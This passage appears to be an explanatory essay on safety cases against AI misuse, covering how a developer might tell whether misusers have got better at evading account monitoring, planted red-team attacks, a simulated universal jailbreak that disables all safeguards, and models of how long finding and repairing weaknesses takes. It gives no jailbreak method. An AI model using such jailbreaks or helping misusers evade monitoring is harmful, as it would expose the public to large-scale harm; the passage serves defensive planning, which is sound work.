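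Checking random accounts for missed attacks would help very little. Suppose there were 10 million accounts, each attack came from a different one, and the developer carefully reviewed 100,000 of them. If misusers had become better at evasion, the developer would expect to find one undetected attacker, with a 35% chance of finding none. Otherwise, it would almost certainly find none.

Planting test attacks works better. Suppose the developer considers the three explanations equally likely and has red-teamers make 10 attacks without telling the people who monitor accounts. If the monitoring catches nine, the chance that better evasion explains the fall drops from 33% to about 1%. The test can still miss better evasion if misusers have found a technique that the red team hasn't.

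Planted attacks can't separate deterrence from displacement, because they don't show where misusers went. For evidence of this, the developer could look at other companies' reports of banned accounts or at the prices of jailbreaks for rival models. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to combine such different kinds of evidence about AI and cyberattacks. These networks link many uncertain quantities, so that evidence about one revises the estimates of the others. A developer could use the same tool to keep all three explanations under consideration and update their probabilities each month.

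### A sudden universal jailbreak

Some changes are too abrupt for monthly updates. Clymer and colleagues used their uplift model to simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment the jailbreak becomes available to everyone. Averaging many runs shows how quickly the risk rises.

After a jailbreak, people already partway through an attempt keep their progress but work faster. Suppose a novice has worked for 60 days and reached a 5% chance of success, which would have taken 10 days without safeguards. After the jailbreak, the novice continues as if on day 10 of an attempt with an unsafeguarded model.

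With the paper's example figures, the risk took three months to pass the developer's threshold, because large-scale harm required a long effort and the jailbreak didn't immediately produce successful attacks. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of finding that the risk is heading past the threshold, by improving its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues conclude that one month is fast enough in this example, though they call the figure arbitrary.

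The developer has to notice the jailbreak before responding to it. If the response takes a full month and the risk passes the threshold after three months, the developer has two months to notice. Under the safety case, the red team therefore keeps searching for jailbreaks throughout deployment. If a small group kept a jailbreak private for 10 weeks, the developer could still have too little time to respond.

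Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. This is doubtful because a public jailbreak can bring back misusers whom the safeguards had deterred. If the extra attempts made the risk rise three times as fast, it could reach the threshold in one month, leaving the developer no time to notice the problem.

Even a well-kept one-month rule is too slow if a universal jailbreak could let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. Clymer and colleagues say this and leave such threats as an open problem. Speed still helps with harm that builds up gradually. If a jailbreak enables $150,000 of fraud a day, fixing it in one day instead of 30 prevents $4.35 million of fraud. But even a one-day fix is too late if a misuser can get everything they need for a major attack in one afternoon.

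*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models defenders who invest in finding weaknesses before an attack and repairing them afterwards. In its numerical experiments, faster repair shortened the time a system stayed compromised but did not make a compromise less likely. A developer worried about harms that happen quickly therefore has to put more of its effort into finding weaknesses beforehand.

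Discovery can take a long time even under favourable conditions. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if there are N possible attacks, and each unsolved one has at least a probability ε of being found in every round of testing, then the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most

N · (1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one in a weekly round, this formula guarantees a 99% chance of fixing them all only after about four and a half years. It also assumes that every repair works and that later updates never undo it.

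If new features keep adding possible attacks, the developer may eventually block each one and still have some unblocked at any given time. For harms that take only hours, it can't count on fixing every weakness before someone uses it, so it has to rely on the safeguards in place on the day of release or keep the dangerous ability out of the public version.
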